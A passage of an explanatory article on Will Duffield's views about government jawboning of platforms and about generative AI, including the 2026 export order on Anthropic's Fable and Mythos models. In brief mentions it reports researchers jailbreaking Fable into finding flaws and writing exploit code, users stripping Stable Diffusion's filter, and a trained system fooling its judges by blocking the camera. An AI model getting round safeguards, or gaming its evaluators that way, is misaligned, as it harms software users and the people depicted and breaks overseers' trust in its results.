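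The most common demands were for stricter moderation in general. Duffield considers the effects of these demands especially hard to trace. In his example, moderators review ten posts and remove five. After officials demand faster action, the company gives its moderators less time for each post, and they remove seven from a similar group. No user can show that the officials caused a particular removal, because the officials never mentioned specific posts.

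A platform that gives in to one party can anger the other, as Twitter did. In 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein told platforms to do something about Russian interference in elections, "or we will". Twitter later adopted several new rules, including one against distributing hacked material. In October 2020 it used that rule to block a *New York Post* story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop. At a Senate hearing the next month, Republicans attacked Twitter for interfering in the election, while Democrats wanted it to remove more. Duffield blames threats like Feinstein's for the rule, but Twitter also had its own reasons to keep Russian operatives off its service.

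Duffield's best evidence that pressure worked is a March 2019 letter in which Senator Bob Menendez asked Twitter to remove links to blueprints for 3D-printed guns and named one user, @IvanTheTroll. Menendez cited a court order, but it applied to a different group and did not bind Twitter. Twitter suspended the user five weeks later. It first justified the suspension with a rule that covered only advertisements, and by June it had published a new rule against sharing instructions for making weapons. Menendez and four other senators had sent a softer letter the year before, which did not name a user or claim that the links were illegal, and it had little effect. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the accusation of illegality made the 2019 letter more effective.

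An open threat could also fail. Facebook had removed a video in which Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, fantasised about putting officials' heads on pikes. In November 2020 Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded that it also remove Bannon's account. When Zuckerberg refused, Blumenthal said that breaking up Facebook was probably necessary, but Facebook kept the account.

### His remedies

Duffield expects little from lawsuits. Most users never learn that an official was involved, and those who suspect it struggle to prove it. Representative Adam Schiff wrote to Amazon in 2019 to ask what it was doing about vaccine misinformation, and Amazon soon removed videos by a vaccine-sceptical doctors' group. The group sued Schiff and lost, because his letter had not mentioned the group and the judge saw no clear link between the letter and the removal. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause,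 which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, would have barred the suit anyway.

Winning a lawsuit may not help much either. The court in *Dart* ordered the sheriff to stop, but Visa and Mastercard never returned to Backpage. In a 1987 case, a court held that an Arizona prosecutor had unlawfully pressured a telephone company into disconnecting a sex line, but left the company free to exclude such lines under its own policy. A court can't simply order a platform to keep a post forever, because the platform has First Amendment rights too.

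So Duffield suggests that Congress, which can discipline its own members, adopt a rule against "demanding the private suppression or deprioritization of protected speech". Members of both parties had complained about the other side's jawboning, so they might prefer a general ban to an escalation by both sides. The wording doesn't quite match his analysis, however. It doesn't require a threat, so it would forbid a senator from even asking a platform to demote a false story, and it doesn't cover demands to carry speech, such as Trump's.

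His final check is voters, who can punish pressure too subtle to prove in court. He admits that people may dislike jawboning in general but support it when their own side does it. The 2024 election gave little sign that voters were using this check, since they returned Trump to office even though his 2020 threat to close down platforms is one of the paper's examples. Voters had many other issues to consider, which is also a weakness of relying on elections.

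Cato invited Jenin Younes and Adam Kovacevich to discuss the paper with Duffield on 26 October 2022. Younes was a lawyer at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented users in the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Kovacevich ran Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that defends platforms' right to remove harmful content. The Cato Institute's *How Does Government Jawboning Threaten Speech?* lists the questions for the discussion, which were whether jawboning requires a threat, when cooperation with the government is voluntary, and what could be done without violating platforms' rights or inhibiting debate in Congress.

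Younes wanted courts to do more. In *Under Biden, Government Forces Social Media Companies to Censor Americans* (April 2022), she treated the White House's support for "a robust antitrust program" as a warning to the platforms. Her position has one advantage over Duffield's, since lawsuits can force officials to hand over private messages. He acknowledged in the FIRE interview that the *Murthy* litigation had begun to produce such evidence just as his paper went to print.

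Kovacevich's concern for platforms is a reason not to order them to restore the posts of Younes's clients, because such an order would override the companies' own choices. Duffield raises the same concern in his paper. Cato and Chamber of Progress later joined NetChoice (2023) and others in a *Murthy* brief that supported neither the government nor the users.

### Murthy v. Missouri and NRA v. Vullo

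In 2024 the Supreme Court decided two jawboning cases. *NRA v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association said she had pressed them to cut ties with it and had offered insurers leniency over unrelated violations if they did. On 30 May the Court ruled unanimously that she had violated the First Amendment if this was true. It relied on *Bantam Books*, as Duffield had hoped.

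The facts resembled those in his article on banks. One regulator with direct power over an industry had made a recognisable threat, and keeping a single customer was not worth the risk to companies. Despite the ruling, an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* covered the 2021 demands on Facebook and many other contacts between officials and platforms. Two states and five social media users sued, and an appeals court found that several agencies and White House officials had probably violated the First Amendment. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials caused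 the removal of their posts or were likely to do so again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting such posts before some of the contacts.

This was the obstacle Duffield had identified in the Schiff case. It also weakens his argument for the *Bantam Books* test, which he liked because nobody has to prove why a platform removed a post. Users who sue must prove that anyway to establish standing. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that officials would learn from the two rulings that a sophisticated enough campaign might succeed.

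Six days before the hearings, Duffield had predicted that the Court would apply *Bantam Books* but would not fully solve the problem. He was right about *Vullo*, and about the limits of both rulings. He also wanted a new law requiring the government to publish what it says to platforms. In 2022 he had dismissed transparency as impractical, but he was thinking of platforms explaining millions of moderation decisions, which is much harder than agencies keeping a record of their own messages.

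### Brendan Carr and Jimmy Kimmel

The clearest recent example involved broadcast television rather than social media. On 17 September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr hinted that broadcasters could lose their licences and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours. Lawfare called the episode "a textbook case of jawboning".

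The Kimmel case fits Duffield's definition better than his own main example does. Bedingfield had raised a possible change that only Congress could make, while Carr led the FCC, which licenses television stations. Duffield had said in 2024 that the pressure on Facebook would have looked worse if it had come from an agency that approves mergers. Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and dropped Kimmel's show, needed the FCC's approval for a merger at the time. However, the cause was still disputed, and Carr blamed Kimmel's ratings.

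Two of Duffield's colleagues, Thomas Berry and David Inserra, discussed the suspension in the Cato Institute's *Protecting Expression in Crisis*, which called for the same principles whichever party is in power. Younes, who had sued the Biden administration, now considered Trump the greater threat to free speech, according to Reason's *Defend Speech Even When Your Side Hates It* (2025).

Duffield's main remedies from 2022, elections and Congress's internal rules, would not have stopped Carr, who is neither elected nor a member of Congress. ABC brought Kimmel back within a week, after protests from viewers and criticism from some Republicans. That supports Duffield's belief that the public can restrain officials, but the public pressure worked without an election and only because everyone could see what had happened.

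Congress has since considered a law closer to what he wanted in 2024. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) quoted his 2022 paper in support of one bill. CQ-Roll Call (2026) described a plan for a government office to summarise officials' contacts with platforms on a public website, where platforms could also complain of jawboning. Disclosure could help users like those in *Murthy*, who had to sue to find out what officials had said. But it would not deter an official willing to make threats in public, as Carr did on a podcast. FIRE (2025) told the Senate that disclosure was "not enough" and that officials who jawbone must also face consequences.

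## Views on generative AI

Duffield gave his fullest account of generative AI in The Human Progress Podcast's *How AI Could Shape the Future* (2023), an interview with his Cato colleague Chelsea Follett. The episode came out on 7 January 2023, but they probably recorded it in December, because in the transcript Duffield mentions the attention that ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, had drawn "in the past couple of weeks" and describes a March 2022 video as from "earlier this year". He also discussed chatbots on a Cato Institute podcast when ChatGPT was new. According to that episode's two-sentence summary, he considered many of the fears about ChatGPT unfounded.

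Duffield does not seem to have made any substantial statement about generative AI since then. Cato's later work on the subject comes from his colleagues. Inserra (2024) made a free-speech case against regulating it in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, and Jennifer Huddleston discussed AI policy in *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026). Duffield has not said whether he agrees with them.

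### The comparison with the printing press

Duffield sees ChatGPT as an expressive tool. He told Follett about a young man with a cognitive difficulty who ran a lawn-mowing business and spent longer answering customers' emails than mowing their lawns, until he began typing rough notes into ChatGPT and sending the polished replies it produced. Duffield said that when the First Amendment was written, only the pen and the printing press could carry a person's ideas beyond the range of their voice, and that courts have since protected newer inventions in the same way. He therefore believes that taking generative AI away from people would be illegal as well as wrong.

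Duffield concluded that responsibility for misuse should rest with the user. A company may sell a printer without making sure that nobody prints government secrets on it, and video recorders were legal even though people could use them to copy tapes unlawfully. On this view, if someone retrains a model to produce images of child sexual abuse, the police should prosecute that person, not the developer. This applies the "neutral tool" idea from his Section 230 paper to AI. The comparison with printers is imperfect. Makers of such tools do sometimes build in safeguards, such as the features in many colour copiers that block the copying of banknotes, and a printer, unlike a generative model, doesn't add content of its own.

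Duffield also thought it was too early to regulate. He argued that nobody could yet predict how people would use or abuse the technology, and he wanted society to learn this soon because the lessons would apply to more advanced systems. This argument is reasonable while mistakes do little harm, but he did not say how anyone would know when that had changed.

Duffield's last argument was that a law strict enough to prevent misuse would restrict who could use AI, not just what it could produce. He expected development to then move into government and universities, as he thought had happened with nuclear energy, where military needs would shape it. "Closed AI is more likely to be military AI," he said. He did not object to companies choosing to keep their own models closed. He also thought strict regulation was unlikely because legislators had more pressing concerns.

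### Eshoo's letter on Stable Diffusion

Duffield was partly answering Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California. In September 2022 she wrote to two senior White House officials about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released the month before. It was an open model, meaning anyone could download, run and alter its files.

Eshoo's letter, available from Vote Smart, described pictures of violently beaten Asian women that people had made with Stable Diffusion and posted in chat rooms, as well as pornography that appeared to show real people. The model came with a filter for offensive images, but users could easily bypass it because they had the code. Stability AI's chief executive had told users to make such material on their own hardware. Eshoo asked the White House to consider export controls, which the United States already applied to technical data with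 both civilian and military uses.

Duffield replied that if a removable filter made a model unsafe, there was "no real way to democratize AI", since every model would have to stay on a platform controlled by its owner. Eshoo had not condemned all open models, and she praised the aim of wider access, which she wanted to achieve through a national research cloud. But Duffield was right that her standard would rule out almost all open models, because people who have the files can usually remove the safeguards.

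Duffield was less convincing on enforcement. Eshoo wrote that nobody could know how many illegal images people had made, because they made them on their own computers. The police can prosecute someone who shares such an image, but they will rarely learn about one that stays on a hard drive. A rule that blames only the user also does little for the woman in a fake pornographic picture when that user is anonymous.

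### Whether AI output is protected speech

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, Peter Salib argued that a chatbot's answers are not anyone's protected speech. He reasoned that developers build chatbots to produce text on nearly any subject, including opinions the developers would reject, and that users ask questions to get something they have not already thought of. When Salib had GPT-4 write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, it put cream in the dish, which the traditional recipe does not contain. He argued that the mistake was the model's, not his, and that a model has no constitutional rights.

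A user can still adopt the output as their own speech. At the end of the interview, Follett told Duffield that ChatGPT had suggested most of her questions, which she had reworded. He had noticed nothing unusual. By Salib's reasoning, the questions became Follett's own speech when she chose to ask them, but the government would have more freedom to regulate what ChatGPT could suggest to her.

Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for speech, as Duffield called it, but this supports Duffield's position less than he assumed, because courts often protect tools such as loudspeakers less than speech itself. Courts can uphold a law that limits a tool if the law serves a substantial purpose other than suppressing ideas, is reasonably well targeted and leaves people other ways to communicate. Salib thinks a ban on outputs that give real help in making chemical weapons would pass this test.

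In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment fully protects AI output. He relies on the public's right to receive information from any source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Barthold also argues that developers act as editors when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. On the tools used to produce speech, he points out that the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

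The two disagree most about how strong the right to receive information is. Salib relies on a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear, while Barthold calls that case "a wash". Salib has the better argument about weapons, since a rule against recipes for nerve agents is not aimed at anyone's opinions. But the 1972 case allowed the government to exclude a speaker because of his politics, and Barthold warns convincingly that a similar rule for AI could let officials decide what chatbots tell people about an election.

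His argument about editors would be awkward for Duffield, because if a chatbot's answers are partly the developer's own expression, it is harder to say that only the user is responsible for them.

Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots. The think tank AEI reported that the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled.

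### Section 230 and AI output

Duffield has apparently never said whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. The law applies only to information provided by someone else, and a chatbot's answer may not qualify. Perault (2023) took this view in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, a few weeks after Duffield's interview came out. According to Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that the law's text already excludes AI output, but that Congress should confirm this before courts decide otherwise.

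On the other side, the R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* opposed a bill that would remove any such protection. It gave the example of a user who tells a chatbot to invent a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. Duffield's rule works well in that case because the user asked for the lie.

Holding users liable for AI output works badly when the user has done nothing wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish the claim, so Walters had no user at fault to sue. He sued OpenAI and lost in 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

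According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, no company had seriously tested Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. The paper suggests that companies have a reason to avoid testing it, since a court might also decide that AI output is not speech, which would remove their First Amendment defence.

In his 2021 paper, Duffield accepted that a website loses protection when it helps create unlawful content. If he applied that principle to chatbots, he would probably have to agree with Cox, at least about false statements that the user did not ask for.

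### The risks he took seriously

Duffield divided the dangers of AI into alignment and misuse. Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match those of people. He illustrated the problem with a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a powerful system to make paperclips. Without any malice, it turns the whole Earth into paperclips because nobody told it when to stop.

He then asked "aligned with who?" Everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips by an AI, but people disagree about most other things, so he thought many questions about alignment were really about whose values an AI should serve and who might misuse it. This leaves out the technical problem that an AI may not learn the intended goal even when everyone agrees on it. Salib describes a system that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera,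 which made the people judging it think it had succeeded.

Duffield worried less than most people about fake images and videos, because he thought they persuade only in a believable context. His example was a March 2022 video in which Ukrainian President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video convinced nobody, because Zelensky had been on the streets of Kyiv days earlier, urging people to keep fighting.

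But Zelensky was one of the most closely watched people in the world. A clerk who gets a message in her manager's voice has much less to check it against. AI can also supply the context. Salib cites an experiment in which language models read the Wikipedia pages of British members of Parliament, wrote a short biography of each, and used the biographies to write personalised emails designed to trick them. A pornographic fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

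Duffield was more worried about physical attacks. He said most would-be terrorists are not very bright and often fail for that reason. The FBI sometimes gives them fake bombs and then arrests them. An AI assistant might help them build real ones, and "it's not going to arrest them afterwards".

Punishing the user does not solve this problem. An attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison, and a trial comes too late for the victims. Salib similarly argues that lawsuits can do little to deter someone from starting a pandemic, because nobody could pay for the damage. He therefore wants the government to have dangerous models tested and, if necessary, blocked before release.

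Duffield saw a role for punishment, but he also agreed that getting the limits on models right was important. He feared, however, that reserving AI for "the vetted or powerful" would widen existing gaps in wealth and power, and he thought many kinds of misuse would be worse if only some people had the technology.

Computer security offers some evidence for both his worry and his answer. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that AI had suddenly enabled mediocre bug hunters to find extremely complicated software flaws, though they still needed to know a little about security. Defenders need the same models to find and repair the flaws first, so wide access helps them too. That argument does not apply to bombs, because having the same chatbot does not protect people from a bomb that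 someone else builds.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Duffield had told Follett that he was "very skeptical" of putting generative AI under military export rules. The Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026, though it acted against a closed model, not an open one like Stable Diffusion.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both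 models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Stamos reached a similar conclusion. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what its legal basis was and whether unrestricted open models had the same abilities.

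Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the order on 30 June after a review. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved organizations.

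Duffield was wrong to expect that the government would lack the will for strict controls, although he was speaking about the near future. He was right that such controls would restrict access, since this one cut off everyone from students to hospital security staff. However, the dispute ended with a limit on what the model would produce, which he had thought a less likely form of regulation. Neither Anthropic nor the members of Congress based their objections on the First Amendment. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic even supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process.

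Vetted access has continued. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access, while the public got Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. This resembles the division Duffield feared between the vetted and everyone else, but it is much narrower, since people like the lawn-mowing man can still use Fable for their emails. Duffield also predicted that closed AI would become mainly military if regulation forced development behind closed doors. Closed AI has not become mainly military, and Anthropic's closed models are commercial products with a very large public following.

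Open models have also become much stronger than Stable Diffusion was. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which Stamos put only a few percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models, on several coding tasks. It is too large for an ordinary home computer, but people can cheaply rent the computing power to run it. This strengthens Duffield's case against controlling a single American company, because users can turn to a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off. It also makes his concession about attackers more pressing, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could add a filter to Fable within weeks.
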